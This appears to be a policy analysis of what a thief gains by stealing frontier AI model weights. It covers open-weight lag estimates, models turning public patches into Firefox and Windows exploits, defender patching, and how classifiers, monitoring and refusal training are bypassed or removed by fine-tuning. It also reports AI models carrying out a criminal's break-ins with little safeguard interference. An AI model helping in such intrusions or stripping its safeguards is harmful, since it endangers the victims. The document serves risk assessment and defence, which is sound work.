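Whether open-weight models catch up more slowly in hacking than in other abilities depends on which tasks the testers choose. They appear to do so in Epoch's figures, but CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in hacking. A model can also catch up in one hacking skill before another. In its developer's figures, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws but remained behind both at exploiting them. Stolen weights can therefore lose their advantage over open models for some uses sooner than for others.

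Testers also disagree about what counts as catching up. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated its index many times from random resamples of the test results. It used a lenient rule, counting an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the general lag grew from four months to six.

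The estimated lag also depends on which dates are compared. AISI compared the release dates of two similar models. Epoch's general estimate takes the best open-weight model available each day and counts back to the last date when it would have matched the frontier. If that model was four months behind at release and no better open-weight model appears for two months, the estimate grows to six months. Barry's figure of six to seven months also depends on the starting date. Counting back from the figure's publication gives mid-March to mid-April 2026, which includes the announcement of Mythos Preview. Counting back from the release of GLM-5.3's weights gives late January to late February, before that announcement. The starting date therefore affects whether GLM-5.3 counts as having caught up with Mythos Preview.

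Most of the known errors make the lag of open-weight models look too short. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Its index also leaves out unreleased models, which may be the ones a thief would most want. AISI says it made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, a smaller error that makes the lag look too long. For hacking, four to seven months is a reasonable working estimate of the lag behind released models. The lag behind companies' unreleased models is longer, but nobody outside those companies can measure it.

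### How long a thief's head start lasts

The head start depends on when the theft happens as well as on the lag. Let L be the number of months from a closed model's release until a free model matches it, t the number of months from the release to the theft, and s the number of months the thief needs to get the copy running. The head start H is then

H = L − t − s.

If the thief takes the model before its release, t is negative and the head start grows. The following values assume that the thief needs one month to get the model running:

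| Time of theft | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months after release | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| On the day of release | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Four months before release | 7 | 10 | 13 |

Suppose a free model matches a new model four months after its release, and a thief needs one month to get a stolen copy running. Someone who steals the model three months after its release then gains no head start, while someone who steals it four months before its release gains seven months.

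Mythos Preview allows a rough check with real dates. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. If GLM-5.3 counts as the first free model to match it, the match came 143 days later, on August 28. A thief who copied the weights on announcement day and took 30 days to get them running would have had a 113-day head start. If Anthropic had finished the model 90 days before the announcement and the thief had copied it then, the head start would have been 203 days with the same setup time. Counting GLM-5.3 as a match is generous because it did worse on long attacks, so the real head start might have been longer.

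The calculation assumes that future lags will resemble past ones, because testers can measure a gap only after it has closed. It also assumes that a free model with similar test scores is an adequate substitute, that the thief doesn't improve the stolen copy and that nobody publishes it. Publication would end the head start that day, since anyone could then download the stolen model for free. The figures for an unreleased model also assume that the lag after release is the same however long the developer waits to release it. But other companies keep improving their models in the meantime, so a model that stays internal for a year might have a free match soon after its release.

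Comparing a stolen model only with free ones also exaggerates what a thief gains if the model is already on general sale. Anyone can pay to use such a model, subject to the provider's safeguards, so the thief mainly gains freedom from monitoring and refusals. The thief gains more from a model with restricted access, such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available only to selected organizations, and more still from an internal model that nobody outside the company can use.

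In some ways a head start is less flexible than a secret exploit. The owner of an exploit may do best to save it for a crisis, because using it makes it more likely to stop working. Running a stolen model on private machines doesn't have this effect, so persistence and stealth in Axelrod and Iliev's formula are equal and the best policy is always to use it. A thief who waits loses part of the head start. A government might hesitate to use the model because doing so might reveal the theft. But the developer's discovery of the theft wouldn't disable the copy, whereas the NSA's discovery that EternalBlue had been stolen led to a patch.

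When free models catch up with the stolen one, the thief still has a model as good as the best of them. It has lost only the value that came from other people having nothing similar.

### How much a theft adds

Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that frontier weights are worth little to a thief if free models are only a couple of months behind. A government that stole a model would struggle to make money by selling access, because it couldn't run the model as cheaply as the developer. Another government might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but it could also wait for a free equivalent. The weights also reveal little about how the developer trained the model. Banerjee makes an exception for unreleased models, especially those that speed up AI research.

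For example, Banerjee imagines a future OpenAI model that makes AI research five times as fast. Suppose a rival government steals it four months before release, and the lag is seven months. The table gives the government a head start of ten months. If all of its AI research became five times as fast, it would do 50 months' work in those ten months.

The gain would probably be much smaller. AI research requires experiments, and a government with few advanced chips couldn't run five times as many just because it had a better assistant. OpenAI would also have the model, so the thief would be keeping up with OpenAI rather than overtaking it. But Banerjee's exception is sound, and may matter more than the rule, because even a smaller acceleration could let the thief use the stolen model to build a better one within the ten months. The thief would then still have an advantage when a free equivalent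 of the stolen model arrived.

People who worry more about theft can reply that a few months may be decisive even if the model does nothing for AI research. Whether they are right depends on how long the results last. A criminal who uses a stolen model to write more convincing fraudulent emails has an advantage over other criminals only until they can download something similar. A spy agency might spend the same months breaking into networks, copying secrets and installing attack frameworks. It would keep the secrets and some of the access after the model had become ordinary. The record of Mythos Preview suggests that five months is enough for a lot of this work. According to Fasano and colleagues, the organizations with early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They were looking for flaws to fix, but a thief with the same model could have searched the same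 programs.

Banerjee's argument also depends on the lag staying short. The evidence so far is mixed and doesn't clearly show the lag widening. Epoch's general estimate rose from three months to four, while AISI's range for hacking fell. Free models took about five months to approach Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits, which is within AISI's range even though that ability was a large jump.

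Free models may still lag behind closed ones for several reasons. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects Kimi K3's weak hacking results with accusations that Moonshot distilled an Anthropic model. If open-weight developers rely on distillation, they will have trouble copying skills that closed models refuse to demonstrate, and more trouble copying a model that the public can't use at all. Stricter chip export rules could also slow them. Developers may decide not to publish their strongest models, or governments may block their release. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, and Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-source models. Weaker free models would let a stolen frontier model keep its advantage for longer, so a policy that keeps dangerous abilities out of free models also makes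 closed models more worth stealing.

The remaining objection to Banerjee is that old abilities still do harm. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Security researchers received a copy of the hacker's working files. The hacker often gave the models only vague instructions and left them to find vulnerabilities, write exploit code and collect data. Both models were about half a year old and no longer at the frontier when the researchers published their account in June 2026. The attacks succeeded because the victims' defenses hadn't improved enough to stop them, just as EternalBlue kept working on machines that nobody had patched.

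This case shows that a model's absolute ability remains dangerous after its advantage has gone, but not that a theft would have made things worse. The hacker got the models through ordinary access, and the providers' safeguards barely interfered. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren adds that the same hacker could now get similar results from Qwen 3.6, which anyone can download and run locally. Once a free model is good enough for crimes of this kind, stolen weights add little, even if the victims remain vulnerable.

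## Can a stolen model produce exploits faster than patches retire them?

A leaked cache like the Shadow Brokers files that people downloaded in 2017 contains a fixed number of exploits, and each patch makes some of them useless on the machines that install it. A stolen model can write exploits that didn't exist when the thief copied it. In the attacks Uren describes, the models wrote exploit code during the break-ins.

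Counting the exploits a model writes can exaggerate this difference. The security researcher Sean Heelan asked systems built on GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 to exploit a single previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript, under varying protections. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.2 shows how AI can generate real-world cyber exploits* reports that they produced more than 40 working exploits. All of them depended on the same flaw, so one patch would stop them all. A thief with a stolen model can keep breaking in only while there are flaws the model can find and exploit. Patches remove flaws from the machines that install them, but they also help attackers find those flaws on machines that haven't been updated.

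### What a patch gives away

A patch for Postern would show attackers that machines without the update still accept overlong file names. Turning that information into an exploit used to take skills few people had, which gave users time to update. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit.

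Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much of this delay AI removes. They chose 18 security patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine. For each patch, a model received the public source code change, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access and couldn't see Mozilla's private bug report. Six models made three attempts at each flaw with their safeguards switched off, as a thief would run stolen weights.

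To prove that they had found the right flaw, the models first had to crash the old engine with an input that did not crash the fixed one. Opus 4.5 did this for two of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 for 11 and Mythos Preview for 14. Then they had to turn the crash into an exploit that could read a file the engine should not be able to reach. Mythos Preview succeeded with eight flaws, Opus 4.8 with two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 with one each. The other two models succeeded with none. Mythos Preview's first exploit took just under an hour, and it had all eight after about 12 hours, counting the fastest attempt at each flaw. The fixes in the sample were public for a median of 19 days before Mozilla shipped them to users.

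Windows was a harder test because Microsoft keeps its source code secret, so the models had to work from the finished programs and a rough machine reconstruction of their code. Xiao and colleagues tested them on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, from January and February 2026. Mythos Preview crashed the system with 18 of them within six hours, for about $2,200. It then built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine, for $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 crashed the system with 15 of the flaws, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with 13 each, but only Mythos Preview produced a full exploit.

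Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and many administrators use such ratings to decide what to patch first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused crashes with 13 of those and took full control with one. Ratings based on what human experts find worthwhile may be a poor guide to which flaws a model can exploit for $2,000.

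The tests left out much of a real attack. The models attacked Firefox's JavaScript engine on its own, but the full browser runs that engine in a sandbox, a restricted process that limits the damage a web page can do. An attacker usually needs another flaw to escape the sandbox. The Windows exploits worked only for someone who could already run programs on the machine. Neither test included finding victims, delivering the exploit or avoiding detection. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its strongest model is far ahead.

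### A free model against the whole browser

In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers tested the complete Firefox browser using GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe giving the model only information that was public when each Firefox version came out. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them, and describes them there as ordinary improvements (KIberblick, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, 2026). GLM-5.3 identified the security fixes without help and built working attacks on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. If a user opened a malicious web page, the attack would have sent the attacker a file from the user's computer. The attacker could also have obtained saved passwords.

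Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The fastest took 12 hours, and the researchers allowed up to 48. They spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early experiments and building a realistic test environment. A criminal starting from nothing might therefore pay well over $1,000 for the first exploit and much less for the next ones.

Every attack on the most recent versions needed two flaws, one from the patch gap and another that nobody had made public. Ament and colleagues reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. Such attacks fail once defenders fix either flaw, so this repair should make further ones harder. The team also spent around $100,000 trying to break into Google's Chrome with GLM-5.3 and failed, though they warn that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

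Mozilla had already begun to release updates about once a week, a schedule that leaves a fix public for up to seven days before users can get it. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit would then have up to five days to use it, compared with 17 days under the 19-day median gap that Xiao and colleagues measured. The shorter window is a large improvement, but it didn't stop GLM-5.3 from compromising every version in the test. To close the window, Mozilla would have to ship fixes within a day or so of publishing them, or keep them private until they ship.

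Keeping fixes private may not be enough either. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source maintainer whose AI agents found an exploit before the public patch existed. The maintainer had given them only a rough description of the flaw. Programmers usually have to discuss a fix while preparing it, and a hint leaked from that discussion may now be as useful to an attacker as the patch.

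None of these attacks on Firefox required stolen weights. A theft would matter more for targets that free models can't yet break into, which may include Chrome. It would also matter more for software with secret source code, on which Epoch AI has not tested open-weight models. The strongest closed models have also improved since Mythos Preview. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and developed 948 working exploits that raise a user's privileges. A thief who had such a model while free ones were still months behind could attack far more software than GLM-5.3's users can.

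A large supply of exploits doesn't necessarily lead to a wave of attacks. Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026) reports that on October 6, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model. A month is a short time, and a victim can rarely tell which model wrote an exploit. But Lambert's observation fits the view that criminals need more than exploits, and that the other steps in an attack still slow them down.

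### Defenders can search first

When the NSA learned of the theft of EternalBlue, it could tell Microsoft exactly which flaw to fix. A developer can't list the flaws that a thief will find with a stolen model, but it still has the original and can run it on important software and report any flaws it finds. It can also do this before any theft. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners so that they could search their own software before attackers had anything similar.

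Firefox had the clearest success. Mozilla usually fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, and 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026. In April it fixed 423 (roughly 420 according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*), about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that the model found 271 of these bugs for a single release, Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, though one such bug is rarely enough to compromise the browser. Some had been in the code for 15 or 20 years. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

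Flaws remained in Firefox after this, and Mozilla wrote at the time that it had not found them all. Anthropic reported that earlier in the year, Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks of searching. Most of the flaws Mythos Preview found later must have already existed, but the older model either couldn't find them or hadn't been pointed at the code that contained them. GPT-6 Cyber has since found another 81. In late October, Firefox 159 still contained 167 security fixes. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) credits all 167 to OpenAI's tools in its headline, which contradicts OpenAI's own count of 81.

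Counts like these also depend on how companies report flaws. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla used to group many internally discovered memory bugs under one public entry and now publishes an entry for each. They add that companies don't have to publish entries for flaws they find themselves. A rise in published entries may therefore reflect changes in reporting as well as in the software.

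How many flaws can be found depends on the model searching for them. A stolen copy of Opus 4.6 would have become less useful against Firefox after April, because a much stronger model had searched the same code and Mozilla had fixed the flaws it found. Defenders who keep getting better models can gradually fix most of the flaws an older stolen model could find. A newly stolen frontier model is more dangerous because defenders may not have had time to search with anything as good.

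The search also creates a lot of work. Security fixes take up 27 percent of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10 percent a year earlier, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). Chrome's developers fixed a record 429 flaws in June. Large organizations seem to be keeping up to some extent. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that notable organizations disclosed that month, about 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

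Volunteer projects have had much more trouble. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on unpaid maintainers. By May 22, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these serious ones and judged 90.6 percent to be real, though only 62.4 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

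Progress since then has been modest. In May, Openwall (2026) quoted Anthropic's public dashboard as listing 97 patched flaws of all severities. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) puts the figure at 421 by about the start of September, when the number of findings had risen to 26,153. That is roughly 100 patches a month. Even if only half the findings are real, fixing them at that rate would take more than ten years.

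The patch rate could rise, and Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers make without announcing them. Its records are also hard to trust in detail. Garrity of VulnCheck found only 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, less than half the number on its dashboard. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3 percent. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that so few of the flaws had patches and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. These objections cast doubt on how many serious flaws Mythos Preview found, but they don't weaken the evidence that finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them, since even the smaller number of reports has overwhelmed some maintainers.

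Z.ai's two-week delay in publishing the GLM-5.3 weights was a much shorter version of the same idea. The company gave selected security partners early access and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. According to Axios, it said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. But Anthropic reported that patching a single serious flaw takes two weeks on average, not counting the time users take to install the patch. A maintainer who received a long list on the first day could have fixed only part of it before the weights came out. A theft might give defenders no warning, in which case their only preparation would be whatever searching they had already done.

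### When the supply runs down

Simple arithmetic shows when defenders' fixes reduce what a thief can do. Let B be the number of flaws in a program's current version that the stolen model can find. Every month the maker fixes r of them, or all of them if fewer than r remain, and new code adds another a. While there are plenty left, the number next month is

B − r + a.

If r is larger than a, the supply shrinks until only the flaws in recent code remain, but if r is smaller, the supply grows no matter how hard the maker works.

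The thief needs only one flaw that leads to a working exploit. Let q be the probability that the model can turn any particular flaw into one, and treat the flaws as independent. The probability of at least one exploit is then 1 − (1 − q)^B. Let u be the share of machines that install fixes promptly. The remaining machines never update, and the thief can break into them by using the published patches as a guide. The expected share of machines open to the thief is therefore

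E = (1 − u) + u[1 − (1 − q)^B].

Suppose a stolen model can find 200 flaws in Postern. The maker has access to a model at least as good and fixes 45 flaws a month, while new code adds five. Let q be 5 percent. This figure is invented, and it is well below Mythos Preview's eight successes from 18 Firefox patches because the thief has to find these flaws without a patch to point them out. The table compares a case in which 80 percent of machines install the fixes with one in which 20 percent do.

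| Months after the theft | Findable flaws left | Machines open if 80% update | Machines open if 20% update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 80 | 99% | 100% |
| 4 | 40 | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 5 | 38% | 85% |

The maker's work seems to provide almost no protection for the first few months. After four months, the maker has cut the number of findable flaws by 80 percent, to 40, but the thief can still expect to get into nine machines in ten because only one of those flaws has to work. The thief's success rate falls in the fifth month, when the maker clears the backlog. After that, most of the remaining danger is to machines that don't update.

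Now suppose Postern's maker is a small team that can fix only ten flaws a month. A year after the theft, the program still has 140 findable flaws, and the thief can expect to get into nearly every machine, even if all the hospitals install every patch the day it comes out. Many of the projects in Anthropic's scan are probably closer to this case than to Firefox's.

Makers can also make each flaw less useful to an attacker. Suppose Postern's maker puts the part that reads documents in a sandbox, so that most flaws alone no longer allow a break-in and q drops to 1 percent. With 40 flaws left and 80 percent of machines updating, the thief can then break into 46 percent of machines instead of 90. Mozilla has evidence that such measures work against AI. Outside researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with certain shared objects in the browser's main process. Mozilla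 locked those objects by default instead of fixing each case separately. Its engineers later saw in the logs of their AI searches that the models had tried this route many times and failed.

Postern's maker did well in the first example partly because its search found every flaw the thief could find. Real searches are less complete, even with the same model. When Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 50 attempts at each of the 18 Firefox flaws, it caused a crash on every attempt for only seven of them. A thief who runs a stolen model for longer, or on different parts of the code, may find flaws that the maker's search missed. A hospital also runs many programs besides Postern, and the thief can attack whichever one has the maker that is slowest to patch.

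### Machines that stay unpatched

The number of findable flaws in a machine doesn't fall if it never installs updates. Xiao and colleagues list industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected household devices among the hardest to patch. Some can be updated only during fixed maintenance periods, some depend on the manufacturer for new software, and some have to run without interruption. The programmer and blogger jyn argues that installing fixes is now harder than finding or writing them. A repaired version of Linux doesn't help a power company that still runs Windows Server 2012. Updating critical systems may also require an in-person visit or careful staging to avoid an outage.

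Hurrying to patch also has risks. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly warned in November that the mass of flaws found by AI could lead to more outages if companies handle it badly.

More fixes can leave such machines worse off, at least for a while. Before April 2026, an attacker had to discover one of the old Firefox flaws to exploit it, but afterward could find it by looking at what Mozilla had changed. This did little harm to Firefox users as a group, since the browser updates itself, but a manufacturer that built an old copy of the same code into a hospital display may never send out the fix.

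A stolen model doesn't change much for old machines that run common software, because attackers can already use exploits such as EternalBlue against them. It probably makes more difference to obscure equipment. A ventilation controller used in 300 buildings may have been safe only because skilled people had little reason to spend a month writing an exploit for it. If a model can do the work for a few thousand dollars, more attackers will find it worthwhile. A model years behind the frontier may be good enough for this, so a stolen copy could remain dangerous to such equipment long after it has stopped being useful against Firefox.

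Patching can still remove much of a stolen model's value for hacking if the software's maker searches for flaws with a model at least as good, fixes them faster than new code adds them, and gets the fixes onto users' machines within days. Firefox comes close to meeting these conditions, but even its weekly updates were too slow to stop GLM-5.3. Most other software is further away. Patching also doesn't limit a model's uses outside hacking, because those don't depend on software flaws.

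## How much more can a stolen model be used for than an exploit?

An exploit for Postern is no use against a hospital that uses a different program to receive scanned documents. It may not work on every version of Postern either, because an update that rearranges the program's memory can break the exploit without fixing the flaw. More powerful exploits have similar limits. EternalBlue worked only on Windows machines that still had the file-sharing flaw and that the attacker could reach over a network. Coruna, a kit of iPhone exploits, worked only on certain older versions of Apple's software.

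Each exploit also gives a particular kind of access. Mythos Preview's Windows exploits, for example, worked only for someone who could already run programs on the machine.

After the break-in, an attacker has much more choice, because an exploit can deliver different kinds of software, known as payloads. The NSA used EternalBlue for spying, but the same exploit later spread WannaCry, which was ransomware, and NotPetya, which destroyed data but was disguised as ransomware. The flaw in Postern could likewise let a spy copy patient records or a criminal shut down a hospital.

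All of these harms start on a machine that runs the vulnerable software, whereas a thief can use a stolen model without ever breaking into another computer.

### One file, many uses

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, gives an idea of the range of tasks one model can do. The model scored 89.6 percent on a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, 85.1 percent on designing proteins that bind to a target and 89.3 percent on operating a desktop computer. It scored 64.9 percent on a simulated robotics test, up from 27.6 percent for the previous version. Some of these scores are for Mythos 5.2 and others for Fable 5.2, but both are the same underlying model, so a thief would get all of these abilities in one file.

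A model can do more in hacking than write exploits. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, cites a test in which a model took more than 246 distinct actions to break into a simulation of the Equifax network that hackers breached in 2017. When Anthropic announced Fable 5 in June 2026, it said models of that class were also good at scouting a network and moving between machines. Someone who steals a model still needs a harness, servers to attack from and some way to avoid detection.

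Stolen weights would probably add less to fraud than to any other use discussed here, because fraud demands less of a model. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and intimate images of people who haven't consented, though there is little systematic data on how often. Free models can already write convincing messages, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A frontier model might keep up months of conversation with each victim, but a fraudster also needs victims' contact details and a way to collect money without getting caught, which no model supplies.

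A government could use a stolen model for surveillance, having it read more messages and transcripts than its staff ever could. Bengio and colleagues warn that systems for analyzing large amounts of data could enable surveillance and social control, but the evidence for this is thinner than for hacking or fraud. Surveillance mainly requires data, which a police state may already have and a criminal gang usually doesn't. Running the model privately would also let a government keep its citizens' data away from a foreign company, although it could do the same with a model that is free to download.

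Biology worries developers more. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, with specialist software but no human help, matched or beat skilled people at designing proteins. Nine of the 14 targets in the study yielded strong candidates for drug design. The company also said it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, and it began sending most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model.

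The protein results concern medicine and don't show that a model can produce a weapon. Producing one would also take materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. Some of these requirements give defenders a chance to intervene. For instance, a supplier of synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences.

A stolen model could also help its new owner build better AI. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes developers as increasingly relying on their own models for AI research. A thief could use the stolen model the same way, which Banerjee thought was the most worrying case. The thief could also use it to train smaller, cheaper models by distillation. They could generate as much training material as their hardware allows, and no provider could cut off the supply. The Cipher Brief argues that China could use this route to get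 around limits on its chip supply.

Research on new models still takes engineers, data and a lot of computing for experiments. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could erase years of technological advantage. That estimate looks too high while free models are only months behind frontier models, unless the stolen model greatly speeds up the thief's research.

A stolen model can add to the risk even when a project also needs other inputs. Suppose a dangerous project succeeds only if both its planning and its laboratory work succeed, and that the two are independent. With invented numbers, say a stolen model raises the chance of good planning from 10 to 60 percent. A group with a 5 percent chance of getting the laboratory work right then goes from a 0.5 percent chance of success to 3 percent, while a group with a 50 percent chance goes from 5 percent to 30. The model makes success six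 times as likely for both groups but adds ten times as many percentage points for the better-equipped one, so the added risk depends on who holds the model as well as on what it can do.

### What happens to the safeguards

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together, and both are the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 for general sale with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation and send them to the weaker Opus 4.8. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organizations with some of these safeguards lifted. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have the abilities that Anthropic reserved for Mythos 5's users.

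These classifiers are hard to get past from outside. A universal jailbreak is a trick that gets around a model's safeguards across many requests. Participants in a program that paid for successful attacks found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though AISI made some progress toward one in a short test. A thief who runs the weights on private hardware doesn't need a jailbreak to get past the classifiers, because they aren't running on that hardware.

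The provider also can't monitor a stolen model. Anthropic keeps traffic from these models for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests. Requests to a stolen copy never reach the company, so it has nothing to examine and no account to ban. Even weak monitoring of a hosted model leaves records that investigators can use after an attack.

A stolen model still has its trained refusals, but they are weak against someone who holds the weights, because refusal training mostly changes how a model responds and leaves its underlying knowledge in place. A thief can undo this training by changing how the model responds to requests about subjects like biology or programming, which takes far less work than teaching it those subjects in the first place.

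Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, so far with little success. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly it complied. To rule out tampering that broke the model, they counted only cases in which it lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general ability. At least one kind of tampering pushed the harm score above 0.74 for every model, including five versions that researchers had hardened against such attacks.

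These models were small, with up to eight billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly finds that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail when people modify a model.

A criminal who only wants a model that won't refuse doesn't need to steal one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit, in which the open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (research that could serve medicine or weapons). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. According to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, security researchers think companies that check their software with closed models may still have an advantage over attackers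 who use open models, because the closed ones are more capable. Attackers who stole a closed model would have one as strong as the defenders', and it would be as compliant as GLM-5.2 once they removed its refusals.

### Making a model more dangerous

A thief might also fine-tune a model to improve its dangerous skills. OpenAI studied this possibility before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical experts, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, using OpenAI's own training methods.

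The researchers cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while keeping its general abilities. They then trained it on specialist biology material and trained it to use a web browser better. Its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. But the final model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on only one of four internal tests, by one point, and it did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1.

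The model's hacking improved much less. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Neither it nor o3 completed an attack without hints in any of five simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching open-source code in private, but would risk discovery on a live system.

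According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI considers a model at that level to significantly increase the risk of severe harm.

The experiment is less reassuring about stolen weights than about gpt-oss. It suggests that fine-tuning easily removes refusals but adds little ability to a model that has already been trained extensively. The danger of a stolen model therefore depends mainly on how capable it already was, and a thief would probably choose a stronger one than gpt-oss. Models have also improved quickly. In 2025 neither gpt-oss nor o3 could get through the simulated networks without help, but about a year later the open-weight Kimi K3 completed AISI's long simulated attack once. The experiment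 may have understated even what gpt-oss could do, because it used a simple harness and no examples of real zero-days.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the knowledge they withhold. A developer could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. OpenAI did a little of this with gpt-oss, cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect. The model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without the cut.

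More thorough filtering worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Some learned from all the data and others from filtered versions. The simplest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of suspect words, which made up about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. Another version used a small AI classifier to check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as the training.

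O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on biology that is related to weapons research but harmless in itself. The filtered models scored much lower than the others, and no better than chance on one version of the test. Their performance in other subjects did not noticeably suffer. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing material, which used about 300 million tokens. Attackers usually need no more than several hundred steps to undo defenses that developers add after training.

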